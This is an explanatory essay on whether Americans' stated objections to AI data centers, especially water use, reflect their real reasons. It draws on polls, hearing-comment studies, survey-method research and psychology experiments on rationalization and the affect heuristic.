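# Telling proxy grievances from real concerns in public attitudes toward AI

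## What a proxy grievance is, and why water use raised the question

A proxy grievance is an objection that stands in for another one. For example, a resident tells the town council that a proposed building will use too much water, but she would change her mind if a different company were behind it. Political scientists and pollsters have argued for decades about objections like this in disputes over nuclear power, wind farms and genetically modified food. Since 2025 they have been arguing about them in disputes over AI, especially over data centers, the buildings full of computers that run it.

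Americans turned against data centers quickly. Since August 2025, Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy and climate, has asked national samples of registered voters whether they would support or oppose a data center near their home, after explaining that data centers house the servers behind the internet, apps and AI. In the first wave, 43% were in favor and 42% against. By February 2026, Heatmap reported, 28% were in favor and 52% against. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that opposition reached seven in ten in May and 75% in August, when 61% were strongly opposed and strong support had fallen from 13% to 4%. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans, 65 among independents and 75 among Democrats. In October, Heatmap asked 2,500 voters what one-time cash payment would get them to accept a data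 center nearby. A majority said no sum would, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026).

Other pollsters have found the same drop in support. Change Research (2026) found 51% in favor of local construction and 26% against in March 2025, but about 25% in favor and 65% against in April 2026. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported for Gallup that 71% opposed a local AI data center. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition rose 12 points after March 2026, while people's expectations of AI barely changed. By contrast, Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, found 38% in favor and 34% against in June, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The exact level of opposition depends a good deal on who asks and how, but the shift toward opposition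 is hard to doubt after the elections of November 3. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 local ballot measures on data centers that day, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46.

Few of these people speak from experience. Fortune (2026) reported that 8% of Americans say they know for sure that a data center stands near their home, while the Pew Research Center puts 38% of the population within five miles of one. Many people therefore live near a data center without having noticed it. Fortune also reported that when Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, they most often cited water and energy use and the price of electricity. The water complaint made commentators suspicious because the country's data centers use rather little water.

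### Why data centers use water, and how much

Computers turn the electricity they use into heat, which a data center has to move outdoors around the clock. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, describes a common design with three loops. In the first, cool air or liquid passes through the racks of computers and warms up. That heat moves to a second loop, usually of chilled water, and then through a chiller (essentially a very large refrigerator) to a third loop, which releases it outside. Most of the water is lost in this last step. In an open cooling tower, warm water falls as spray through a rising current of air, and some of it evaporates, carrying the heat away. A dry cooler instead works like a car radiator, with fans blowing outside air over a coil of hot fluid, and evaporates no water. Developers often advertise "closed-loop" cooling, but the phrase may describe only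 the loops inside the building, which need little water once filled, even if the data center also uses an open cooling tower.

*Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) explains that dry cooling uses less water than evaporative cooling but more electricity. Generating that extra electricity also uses water, since many power plants evaporate water for cooling. Analysts call the water a data center takes in on site "direct use" and the water its power plants use "indirect use." They also distinguish withdrawal, the water someone takes from a river or aquifer, from consumption, the part that does not go back.

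Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, estimated that American data centers consumed 17 billion gallons of water directly in 2023, or about 47 million a day, and about 12 times as much indirectly, as Latitude Media reported. New York City alone supplies around 1 billion gallons on an average day, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026). *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) projects that data centers will account for 0.6% to 1.1% of all US public water withdrawals by 2030. The data center figures are uncertain because many operators disclose nothing and, as Masanet shows, analysts' study design choices can shift a US estimate roughly 24-fold. Electricity use is a bigger issue and is better measured. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), also from the Berkeley laboratory,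 estimates that data centers used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024 and projects 11.8% by 2030, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%.

A single data center's water use can differ greatly from the national average. The Pacific Institute (2026), a water research organization, found withdrawals from 270 gallons a day at one data center to 3.9 million at another. New York supplies about 120 gallons a day per resident, so the larger withdrawal would supply a town of about 30,000 at that rate. A typical facility consumes 74% of what it withdraws, according to the Pacific Institute's *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* Location matters as much as size. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) found that, of 4,147 American data center sites, about three-quarters face water stress in at least one month of the year, and 12% face it all year.

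Yearly totals also don't show peak demand, which tends to come in the hottest weather. Han and colleagues looked at capacity, the amount of water a town's pipes and treatment plants must be able to deliver at that peak. If data centers keep using water at their 2024 intensity, they may need between 697 and 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity through 2030, roughly enough to supply another New York City. The burden falls on the few communities that host them. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* reports a projected 33% rise in water rates over two years in Newton County, Georgia, as customers absorb the cost of new infrastructure.

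People who call the water objection a proxy usually start from the national figure. That is the wrong figure for a household in Newton County, or in a desert town where a cooling tower is planned. The suspicion is more plausible when the speaker lives nowhere near a data center, or lives near one that uses very little water.

### Stated reasons and drivers

A *stated reason* is the objection a person gives when asked or in public. A *driver* is a belief or feeling that, if it changed, would change the person's support or opposition. A proxy grievance is a stated reason that stands in for a different driver, whether or not the speaker knows it.

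A false concern can still be a driver. Karen Hao's bestseller *Empire of AI* gave a figure for water use that was a thousand times too high. Andy Masley, a blogger who has checked many claims about AI and water, caught the mistake, and Hao issued a correction. A reader who believed the original figure might have signed a petition against a project in her county because of it. Her concern would be false, but it would still be her driver, because she would not have signed if she had known the correct figure.

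An accurate complaint can also be a proxy. Suppose a landowner lives next to a site that will draw three million gallons a day in a county that is short of water all year. He hates having trucks and floodlights on former farmland, but at the hearing he talks about the aquifer, because the board can refuse a permit over an aquifer and can't refuse one over his feelings about farmland. Everything he says about the aquifer is correct, but it is still a proxy, because a switch to dry cooling wouldn't win him over. Hydrologists can therefore find out whether a water complaint is accurate without learning whether water is the reason for the opposition.

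The definition, and every test of it, is complicated by people who have more than one sufficient reason to oppose a project. Suppose a woman would oppose it over her electricity bill alone, and also over AI alone. She would still be against it if her bill were frozen, or if she were convinced that AI is harmless. Each test, run separately, would suggest that the concern it removed was a proxy, and both conclusions would be wrong. Opposition that survives the removal of one harm is therefore evidence of a proxy only if the person had no second sufficient reason. Because a town includes people with different combinations of reasons, it also makes more sense to ask how much of the opposition a given concern accounts for than whether the opposition is "really" about water.

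### What people run together under "proxy"

At least five different things go by the name, and they would leave different traces.

The crudest is concealment, in which the speaker knows the real reason but hides it because it would sound selfish or silly, such as the resale value of a house or a fear that AI will end the world. Survey researchers use the term *sensitivity bias* for misreporting because a truthful answer feels embarrassing or risky. If people are concealing their reasons, they will give one answer under their own names and another when nobody can trace it to them. A *list experiment* makes answers untraceable by asking how many items on a list apply to the respondent, never which ones. Concealment seems a poor fit for AI. Nearly half of the people in one Heatmap poll said outright that they were pessimistic about what AI would do to their lives, which suggests that people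 aren't very ashamed of the opinion.

The landowner at the hearing chooses his argument because he knows it counts there, not because he is embarrassed about the farmland. His stated reason, like one given to hide an embarrassing motive, is a *pretext*, a proxy grievance that the speaker gives knowingly. A list experiment would miss it, because he would readily tell a pollster about the farmland. Comparing settings should reveal it, since his reasons should change between the hearing, a survey and a conversation at home while his opposition stays the same. *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, explains why water in particular would attract this kind of use. Critics who attack AI over copyright or jobs have to argue about fair use or productivity, but nobody is in favor of wasting water. This is a plausible account of why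 a complaint spreads, though the essay has no survey data behind it, and people may also sincerely hold a complaint that is safe to make.

A *rationalization* is a proxy grievance the speaker believes. Her dislike came first and the reason came later, but she doesn't know this. Interviewing the same people more than once can provide a clue, because the attitude should appear before the belief about water. Another clue is the *halo effect*, the tendency of people who dislike a thing to believe every bad claim about it. Someone who rationalizes should accept bad claims about water, noise and cancer about equally readily, including claims an experimenter has made up. If she learns that the local data center will use hardly any water, she should accept the fact, stay opposed, and find another reason.

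Commentators rely most on that last sign, and it is weaker than it looks. The Algorithmic Bridge treats the survival of the water complaint after so many corrections as the key to the matter. But people may discount a correction because they distrust its source, which is hardly irrational when the figures come from a developer. Changing the subject can also be reasonable. If a developer answers a complaint about water by promising dry coolers, the facility will use more electricity, and a neighbor who then brings up the grid has noticed that the burden shifted from water to power.

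A complaint about water can also be shorthand for a wider one. "They're taking our water" can mean that a rich company is taking a local resource and sending the benefits elsewhere while the neighbors pay. The speaker isn't hiding this and would explain it if asked. In a case like Newton County the literal complaint and the wider one are both true, as they can be with electricity. NationofChange reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found 130 transmission projects approved in 2024 in one seven-state region solely to connect private data centers. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and more than 95% of that went into charges that all retail customers pay. If people object mainly to unfairness, they should tolerate the same water use from a user who gives something back, and their opposition should fall when the company covers the costs, even if it uses as much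 water as before. A leaflet about gallons would not address their objection. Whether to call this a proxy is partly a matter of taste, since the water is both a fair example of the wider complaint and a stand-in for it.

The last case is the reader of the wrong figure in Hao's book. Her mistaken belief drives her opposition, so it isn't a proxy, although people often take it for one. If someone she trusts corrects the belief, her opposition should fall and stay down. Among otherwise similar people, those who never came across the false claim should object less.

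It is easy to pick up mistakes like hers from the news. Masley traces one statistic, a 267% rise in electricity prices, to a wholesale price at a single point on the grid, near a New York nuclear plant that had recently closed. Journalists and politicians then repeated it as a rise in household bills. Coverage has also grown quickly, though not all of it was wrong. Masanet counted about 8,000 English-language news stories mentioning data centers and water in 2021, more than 24,000 in 2025, and more than 50,000 in the first half of 2026.

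A sincere rationalizer and a misinformed opponent sound identical in an interview, because both cite water and believe what they say. That leaves room for Masley and The Algorithmic Bridge to explain the concern differently, even though the newsletter takes most of its facts from Masley and both agree that people have greatly exaggerated AI's water use. The Algorithmic Bridge concludes that a belief so wrong and so stubborn must be serving some other need, while Masley concludes that people heard something alarming and believed it.

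### The two readings, and who holds them

In August 2026, Masley argued that Americans oppose data centers because of what they think data centers do to water, power and the surrounding areas, and that they learned these beliefs from years of news coverage. He thinks opinions about AI matter to only a minority of opponents. He says he could be "getting this one pretty wrong".

Writing for the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, Cole (2026) takes the other side in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, based on an experiment that compared data centers with other unpopular facilities. Cole argues that people object out of anxiety about AI and distrust of developers, Big Tech and the federal government. Part of this is what researchers call *diffuse distrust*, a general lack of trust in AI, its makers or the authorities that is not tied to a specific harm. Cole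 also finds some ordinary NIMBYism ("not in my backyard"), in that people expect the benefits to go to places far from home. Neither author accuses opponents of lying. Masley describes mistaken drivers, while Cole's account is closer to rationalization or shorthand.

Others interpret the opposition differently. Lundry thinks voters in November were angry about the cost of living, and that data centers were the part of it they could see. Mike Greenfield, whose firm conducts Heatmap's polls, told Pluribus News that the opposition is "mostly about energy costs". Emmet Penney, a historian of nuclear power at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, told Heatmap that AI means change and that data centers therefore represent a loss of control over everyday life.

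Almost everyone in the argument has a reason to want their own answer to be right. The Virginia institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) starts from the position that US national security will depend on data centers, and it treats public opposition as an obstacle to American dominance in AI. The consultants whose polling led Axios to call data centers a stand-in for anger about AI have AI labs as clients. Critics of AI gain a mandate if three-quarters of the country secretly agrees with them. Developers can benefit from either answer, since they can fix the problem with dry coolers if water is the real concern and stop answering questions about water if it is a proxy. Masley is the most open about his stake. He worries that AI could become extremely dangerous very soon, and he would have found it more satisfying if the revolt had secretly been about that. He also admits that a backlash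 based on factual claims about data centers would be "very convenient for me personally", because checking such claims is what he does.

Masley raises another difficulty, which affects any future survey. People often don't understand their own motives, so a politician who keeps insisting that the backlash was always about AI, or always about Big Tech, might persuade some opponents that it was. Those opponents would then sincerely give pollsters that explanation.

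## What people say when asked why they object

Pollsters have often asked people why they oppose data centers, with differing results. Water comes out level with energy in one poll, well behind electricity in another, and a point ahead of it in a third. Much of the difference comes from how they asked. A pollster can let people think of their own reasons, give them a list of reasons, or make them choose between two complaints, and each method favors some reasons over others.

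### Answers in people's own words

An open-ended question lets people write their own answers, which the pollster then sorts into categories, a step called coding. Gallup asked a question like this in April 2026, a month after its telephone poll on local data centers. Jones reported that half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) gives more totals: 22% cited quality of life, about 20% cited utility bills and the cost of living, and 16% cited pollution. The figures add up to more than 100% because people could give several reasons.

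The tie between water and energy depends on how Gallup defined its categories. Gallup put answers like "they use too much power" under resources and answers like "my bill will go up" under economic costs, although both may reflect the same worry. A single category for electricity could have totaled anywhere from 18% to about 38%, depending on how many people gave both kinds of answer and how many of the economic answers were about power bills. Water complaints were also split, though on a smaller scale, because Gallup counted using water up as a resource complaint and contaminating it as a pollution complaint.

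The count of people who mentioned AI is uncertain for a similar reason. Gallup put 14% of opponents in a category for negative views of AI in general and 13% in another for specific concerns about AI but, as Masley points out, didn't publish the overlap. The share who mentioned AI could be anywhere from 14%, if everyone with a specific concern also expressed a negative view, to 27%, if nobody was in both categories. So at least 73% explained their opposition without mentioning AI, although nothing stopped them from doing so. This is some of the best evidence for taking opponents at their word.

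Most data center opponents in Gallup's poll didn't mention AI when asked about data centers, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because people tend to stay on the topic they were given. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), which reported voters' feelings about AI in June, only 1% brought up preventing data centers, though 67% opposed having them in their area. Perhaps the two issues are separate in people's minds, or perhaps people who are asked why they object to a building give only reasons about the building.

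People who leave a reason out of an open answer may still agree with it. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. About 62% chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list, but only about 5% came up with it when there was no list. Open-ended questions are therefore good for learning what comes to mind first, which for data centers is likely to be what the news has covered, but they are a poor measure of how many people would agree with a reason if somebody mentioned it.

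Voters often thought of electricity first, even before most of them had turned against data centers. According to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, nearly a third of the substantive open answers in its March 2025 survey mentioned energy demand. That share isn't comparable with Gallup's 18%, because Change Research excluded replies without much content, which raises every percentage.

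### One answer from a list

A Fox News poll in July found that voters opposed data centers by a 40-point margin. Asked for their "primary reason," opponents most often cited energy use, water use and pollution (Balara, 2026, *Cool your servers! Voters reject data centers*). Masley counts this as support for his view. The format has an advantage over Gallup's because it counts each person once and prevents people from adding reasons that hardly matter to them, but it leaves out any second reason they have.

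A list of answers can also make a concern look smaller by dividing it between two options. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) describes a survey of 2,187 people that the California Institute of Technology ran through the polling firm YouGov in March. Asked for their biggest environmental concern about data centers, more than 45% chose electricity use, 27% water use, 12% groundwater contamination and 5% noise. The two water answers add up to 39%, which is much closer to electricity.

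Clark and colleagues suggest that concern about electricity may have overtaken an earlier concern about water. That's possible, but a single survey can't show a change over time. The question also covered only environmental concerns, so it can't show how either compares with concerns about jobs, secrecy or AI. And many respondents may have picked a concern from the list without having a settled opinion. When asked about a national ban, 45% were unsure, and about 10% of the sample supported a ban of some kind while also supporting a data center in their own county, which the ban would have blocked.

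### Ticking boxes and rating concerns

Other pollsters let people endorse as many reasons as they like, either by checking every box that applies or by rating the importance of each reason. People then don't have to choose among their reasons, but they can also easily endorse ones that matter little to them.

The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people how much each of five factors had influenced their judgment: quality of life, the local economy, AI development, the environment and local resources. Close to 80% of opponents said all five had some influence, and supporters answered much the same way. When Gallup asked without a list, at most 27% mentioned AI. People could accurately cite the first figure to argue that the backlash is about AI, or the second to argue that it isn't. The difference is probably mostly people who are somewhat uneasy about AI but wouldn't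 have brought it up, along with some who will say yes to any reasonable-sounding factor.

Ratings also tend to bunch together. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports how many of 2,202 registered voters were concerned about six possible effects of data centers. Electricity bills, unknown subsidies and deals made without public input each concerned 77% of voters, heavy water use 74% and industrial noise 73%. The margin of error is two points, so the poll gives little basis for ranking these concerns. Noise concerned almost as many voters as electricity bills, yet only 5% of the Caltech sample chose it as their main environmental concern.

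Zencity, a company that surveys residents for local governments, got a clearer ranking. Route Fifty's *Water, electricity remain major data center concerns, survey says* reports that 86% of respondents rated the effect on local water as an important factor in whether they would support a data center. 85% said the same of electricity costs, 65% of jobs and 61% of tax revenue. Rating a factor as important is different from opposing data centers, and only 30% of respondents opposed new ones, while 35% supported them and 33% were unsure. A supporter can sincerely rate water as important because she favors a data center only if the town has enough water.

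The order of questions can also affect answers. Gallup (2026) asked its March question about local data centers in an annual survey on the environment. Before asking whether people would accept a data center nearby, interviewers read out a list of environmental problems that included the impact of AI data centers, and 46% of people said they worried about that impact "a great deal." The open-ended question in April was part of a different survey.

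### Forced choices between two concerns

Market researchers developed MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) to deal with ratings that bunch together. Respondents see a few statements at a time, in random combinations, and choose among them. Because they can't say that everything matters, small preferences become visible.

For *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), the polling firm Blue Rose Research and Climate Power, an advocacy group that promotes clean energy, showed 3,034 people several random pairs of statements and asked which statement in each pair was more concerning. People chose the statement that data centers drive up utility costs for nearby families in 64% of the pairs that included it. They chose pressure on local governments to give up public land or farmland 60% of the time, and the risk of power outages 59% of the time. The lack of long-term jobs and approval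 without real input from residents were each chosen 58% of the time, and air pollution from fossil fuels only 51%.

None of the eleven statements in the published results is about how much water data centers use, so the results don't show whether people care more about farmland than about water. Each matchup has one winner and one loser, so win rates should average 50% if the statements appear about equally often, but all eleven published statements won more than half the time. Blue Rose and Climate Power probably also tested statements that did worse, and one of those may have been about water.

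A MaxDiff score is also only relative. A statement could win 64% of its matchups whether people find all of the statements alarming or only slightly annoying. Wording matters a lot too. The second-place statement describes tech companies pressuring local governments, so people may have chosen it because they dislike the companies rather than because they're worried about farmland.

| Poll | How it asked | Water | Electricity |
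|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, for Gallup (opponents only) | Open question, several reasons allowed | 18% for water use | 18% for energy use, with bills in a separate group |
| Clark and colleagues (whole sample) | Biggest environmental concern | 27% for water use, 12% for groundwater contamination | Over 45% |
| ARI (registered voters) | Concern about each effect | 74% | 77% for bills |
| Route Fifty, on Zencity (residents) | Importance of each factor | 86% | 85% for costs |
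| Blue Rose Research and Climate Power (general sample) | Choice between two statements | No published statement on water use | 64% of matchups for utility costs |

Water can look like the dominant concern in one poll result and a secondary one in another without anyone having changed their mind. Suppose a town has 100 opponents who all worry about both water and electricity bills, and 60 of them worry slightly more about bills. If a pollster asks them to rate each concern, 100% say they worry about water. If the pollster asks for their main reason, only 40% choose water, and a journalist might conclude that the fight is about electricity. Real poll results fit this pattern. A large majority of Americans worry about water when a pollster mentions it, but when they have to choose, more of them choose electricity. The Milltown Partners survey also fits. Fortune reported that about half of its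 6,872 voters were concerned about the local environment, but more cited household costs.

### Whether people know their own reasons

All of these formats rely on people knowing why they hold an opinion. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't. They thought people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and, when asked for a reason, give one that seems plausible.

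One experiment they described closely resembles the argument over data centers. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a filmed interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Some students saw him being warm and enthusiastic about his classes, and others saw him being rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both films. Most students who saw the warm version found all three appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Because the films differed in how he treated people, the students' opinion of the man must have affected their opinion of his accent.

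Nisbett and Wilson then asked some of the students whether their liking for the teacher had affected how they rated his looks, mannerisms and accent. The students firmly denied it. The researchers asked other students whether those three traits had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version got cause and effect backwards, saying the traits had made them like him less.

The students' mistake is a rationalization in the sense used here, produced by a halo effect. They weren't hiding anything, so it isn't sensitivity bias. Some commentators attribute the same mistake to opponents of data centers. On this view, opponents dislike the technology company, find the hum of its cooling fans irritating as a result, and believe the hum is why they object.

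Nisbett and Wilson also suggested that participants' wrong answers came from common ideas about what affects people, rather than from observing their own minds. In some studies they asked people who hadn't taken part to guess what would influence someone in that situation, and the guesses closely resembled the participants' explanations. Pollsters could run the same test on data centers by asking people with no opinion on the subject to guess why others object. If their guesses match the reasons opponents give, in the same order, then the opponents' own explanations don't add much information.

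Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that each participant in experiments of this kind sees only one version of events. A student who saw the cold teacher had no warm teacher to compare him with, so it is a little unfair to say the student lacked self-knowledge. Only the experimenters, who had data from both groups, could see that the teacher's manner had changed how people heard his accent. Two years later, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people report accurately on what they are paying attention to at the time, as when they think aloud while solving a problem. They are less accurate when asked afterward to explain why they did something.

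Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people often correctly identify why they acted or felt as they did when the real cause is noticeable and a plausible explanation. A retired couple who looked at their power bill, read that a data center was coming and signed a petition that evening probably know why they signed. People who have absorbed three years of bad news about AI, tech billionaires and dry wells are less able to say which of these moved them. Unfortunately, water is such a plausible reason for opposing a data center that people who know their reasons and people who don't would both name it.

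The students who saw the cold teacher did dislike him and find his accent irritating, and were wrong only about which came first. Similarly, a poll is better evidence that opponents worry about water than that the worry made them opponents. Analysts can avoid relying on people's explanations by calculating how well each worry predicts opposition, a measure called *derived importance*.

### What people say at public hearings

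People also give their reasons at city council and zoning board meetings, where no pollster is asking and their answers may affect what gets built. American Sentiment's *America on Data Centers* (2026) is a database of 10,202 public comments from 906 meetings of 417 local governments this year. Prophecy Gov, an AI startup in San Francisco, runs it, according to Tom's Hardware's *'America hates data centers,' new database reveals*. More than 90% of the comments are negative, and 21% mention AI. Water is the most common concern, though 88% of comments raise more than one. Speakers also often accuse officials of corruption, and American Sentiment considers the overwhelming majority of these accusations false.

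The 21% is in the middle of the range from Gallup's open question, even though one group typed answers for a pollster and the other spoke at public meetings. When speakers name companies, they name the big technology firms 4.3 times as often as the AI labs. But people who attend zoning meetings aren't typical of the public, or even of opponents. At 73% of the meetings, nobody spoke in favor of the data center.

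The political scientists Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) found a different ranking in a larger collection of meetings, reported in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*. They searched nearly 150,000 transcripts from 48 states and found 1,707 meetings that discussed data centers. They split the relevant parts into ten-sentence passages, coded 128 by hand, and used those as examples for an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which classified the rest. The model agreed with the hand coding on 95% of passages for water and 85% for electricity, but only 75% for infrastructure.

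Land use was the most common topic, followed by electricity. Water came sixth, behind economic development, even though the category included sewers and runoff. These results differ from those in American Sentiment partly because Rauh and colleagues included everyone who spoke, and officials and developers have their own preferred topics. The tone depended heavily on who was speaking. In meetings where only officials discussed the data center, positive passages outnumbered negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points. Where more than three-quarters of the discussion came from the public, negative passages outnumbered positive ones by about 60 points.

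The study doesn't measure how often people bring up AI, because its list of topics, which includes traffic, noise, aesthetics and tax incentives, has no category for it. A speaker who talked about chatbots taking jobs might be counted under economic development, or not at all. If the study seems to show that local opposition is about local harms, that is partly because of the categories it used.

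*The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) used an AI model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centers, with about 102,000 comments, and then grouped the arguments against the centers. Resource use made up 42.8%, secrecy or unfairness in how the sites were chosen 34.2%, political opposition 13%, and the accountability of politicians and companies 8%. Resources come first here too, even though people online don't need to persuade a board. That counts somewhat against the idea that people talk about water mainly because a board will listen. However, Koyama and colleagues told the model to classify any post that raised concerns about water or electricity as opposing data centers, which would have added some posts by people who were worried but undecided to the resource group.

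### Rules about which reasons count

Speakers at a hearing have a further reason to choose their words, because the law often limits which objections an official may act on. Cell towers are the clearest American example. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars state and local governments from refusing a tower because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions if those emissions meet federal limits. Courts have read this to cover health effects. The Act also requires a refusal to be in writing and supported by substantial evidence in a written record.

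A resident who is afraid that a tower will give her children cancer therefore gains nothing by saying so. She may even hurt her case, since the company's lawyers can cite her testimony as evidence that the board acted on a forbidden ground. She'll do better to talk about the view or house prices, so the law gives her a good reason to use a pretext. In a 2003 case between AT&T Wireless and the city of Carlsbad, a federal court in California held that worries about property values couldn't justify a refusal if they rested on a fear of radio emissions. The court had to judge whether an otherwise acceptable argument was a proxy grievance. States that wanted to stop new nuclear plants faced a similar constraint, and defended their bans on economic grounds.

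Congress has passed no such rule for data centers, and a resident can say whatever she likes about AI during her three minutes, but it may not help her. A board usually has to judge a special-use permit by standards in the local ordinance, such as traffic, noise, water and sewer capacity, and whether the building suits its surroundings. Those standards seldom cover what the computers inside will be used for. A board that turned down a permit because its members were afraid of AI would risk a lawsuit. The landowner who talked about the aquifer instead of the farmland was responding to rules like these.

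Elected councils have more freedom when they vote on rezoning, because they are making policy rather than applying a standard. If the permit rules are pushing opponents to talk about water, AI should come up less at permit hearings than at rezoning hearings. The best test would follow the same people at both kinds of hearing, since the two may draw different crowds.

For now, the rules are a reason to treat the 21% of hearing comments that mention AI as a low estimate of the share of speakers who care about it. The rules are a less convincing explanation for why water tops the list, because half of the data center opponents in Gallup's poll also cited the resources the centers use, and they had no board to convince.

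## Which beliefs predict opposition

Researchers estimate derived importance by comparing people with one another statistically, rather than asking them for their reasons. If electricity bills drive opposition to data centers, people who expect a data center to raise their bills should oppose it more often than people who don't, whatever reasons either group gives.

Stephen Ansolabehere, a professor of government at Harvard, used the method in a November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). Respondents said whether they would support or oppose four kinds of project nearby, and predicted how a big facility would change the local quality of life, economic growth, pollution, the number of lasting jobs and the price of electricity. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong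 support), an e-commerce warehouse scored 0.61, a car factory 0.57, a data center 0.51 and a petrochemical plant 0.37.

A score of 0.51 is almost neutral, whereas most polls in 2026 found far more opposition than support. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* reports 40% in favor and 32% against. Two-thirds of people expected a data center to raise electricity prices and 58% expected it to add to pollution, but nearly two-thirds also expected long-term jobs, and about as many expected economic growth.

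### Comparing several beliefs at once

People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. The two groups probably disagree about other things as well, and those disagreements may account for some of the gap.

An invented town of 2,000 people shows how this can happen. Half of them expect higher bills. The table gives the share of each group that supports the data center.

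| | Expect higher bills | Expect no increase |
|---|---|---|
| Expect the town to become a worse place to live | 22% of 800 people | 40% of 200 people |
| Expect no harm to the town | 52% of 200 people | 70% of 800 people |
| Everyone | 28% of 1,000 people | 64% of 1,000 people |

In the town as a whole, support is 36 points lower among people who expect higher bills than among those who don't. Among people who agree about the town's future, the gap is 18 points. The other 18 points arise because people who expect higher bills are also much more likely to expect the town to get worse, and that expectation lowers support by 30 points.

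A regression makes this kind of comparison for many beliefs at the same time. For Ansolabehere's five questions, the equation would look roughly like this:

support = b₀ + b₁ × prices + b₂ × pollution + b₃ × jobs + b₄ × growth + b₅ × quality of life + error

The error is the part of a person's support that the five beliefs do not predict. A computer finds the values of b that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Each of these values, called a coefficient, estimates how much support differs between two people who answer one question differently and the other four the same. If all the answers are on the same scale, the analyst can rank the beliefs by the size of their coefficients. In the invented town, the coefficient is 18 for bills and 30 for the town's future.

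When Ansolabehere added the other four beliefs, the electricity gap shrank by about half. The Salata Institute reports that quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, and that the others were about equal. Axios reports that it was twice as important as electricity prices, which doesn't quite match. Neither account gives the coefficients, so the ranking is more reliable than the ratio. The 36-point gap is also imprecise, because only 8% of people (about 80 out of 1,000) expected lower prices, and the share of them in favor could be off by ten points through chance alone.

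### What "quality of life" measures

Ansolabehere's strongest predictor of opposition was whether people thought a data center would make their community a better or worse place to live. That question is close to asking whether they want one, so the predictor may partly restate the attitude he was trying to explain. Quality of life also covers noise, traffic, pollution, jobs and the look of the place, so the answer can predict opposition well without showing which of these to address.

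A second problem is that people may expect life to get worse partly because they expect higher bills. The regression would then attribute some of the effect of bills to quality of life. The invented town's table would look the same, but its practical meaning would change. If gloom about the town has nothing to do with bills, a believable promise to freeze them would raise support by 18 points among people who expect an increase. If the gloom comes entirely from the bills, the same promise would raise support by 36 points. So when the electricity gap halved in the real survey, either half of it reflected other concerns, or half of it arose because expecting higher bills made people expect a worse quality of life.

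Ansolabehere also didn't ask about water, AI or trust in technology companies, so the regression can't show whether any of them matters more than quality of life. The regression splits the effect of closely related beliefs between their coefficients, much as the Caltech poll split concern about water between two answers. Most people who expect jobs probably expect growth too, so a single question about the local economy might have had a larger coefficient than the question on jobs or the one on growth.

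A regression shows why people differ, which may not be why so many of them are opposed. If everyone in a town expected higher bills, a regression on a survey of that town couldn't show that bills mattered, because there would be nobody to compare them with, even though bills might be the reason they all opposed the project. Two-thirds of Americans already agreed about electricity in November 2025, and the more widely people share a worry, the harder it is for a regression to detect its effect.

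### When the dislike comes first

A regression can't show which came first, the belief or the dislike. Someone who already dislikes data centers may conclude that they raise bills, pollute and bring no jobs. The coefficients would look the same if those beliefs had caused the dislike.

Psychologists have shown experimentally that feelings spread in this way. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports a study in which 219 University of Oregon students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short passage about each technology, covering only its risks or only its benefits, and rated the technologies again. One group read that nuclear power has a good safety record and that federal regulators work at every plant. Their average rating of its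 risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage didn't mention benefits.

Finucane and colleagues concluded that people consult a general feeling about a technology when they judge its risks and benefits, and compared the result with the halo effect. Across the 12 combinations of passage and technology, perceived risk and perceived benefit mostly moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.75. Individual students' ratings were less consistent. The passages changed the rating they were meant to change about half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved opposite to the prediction in 23%. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* repeated the experiment in two well-powered studies and again found a strong negative relationship between the two ratings.

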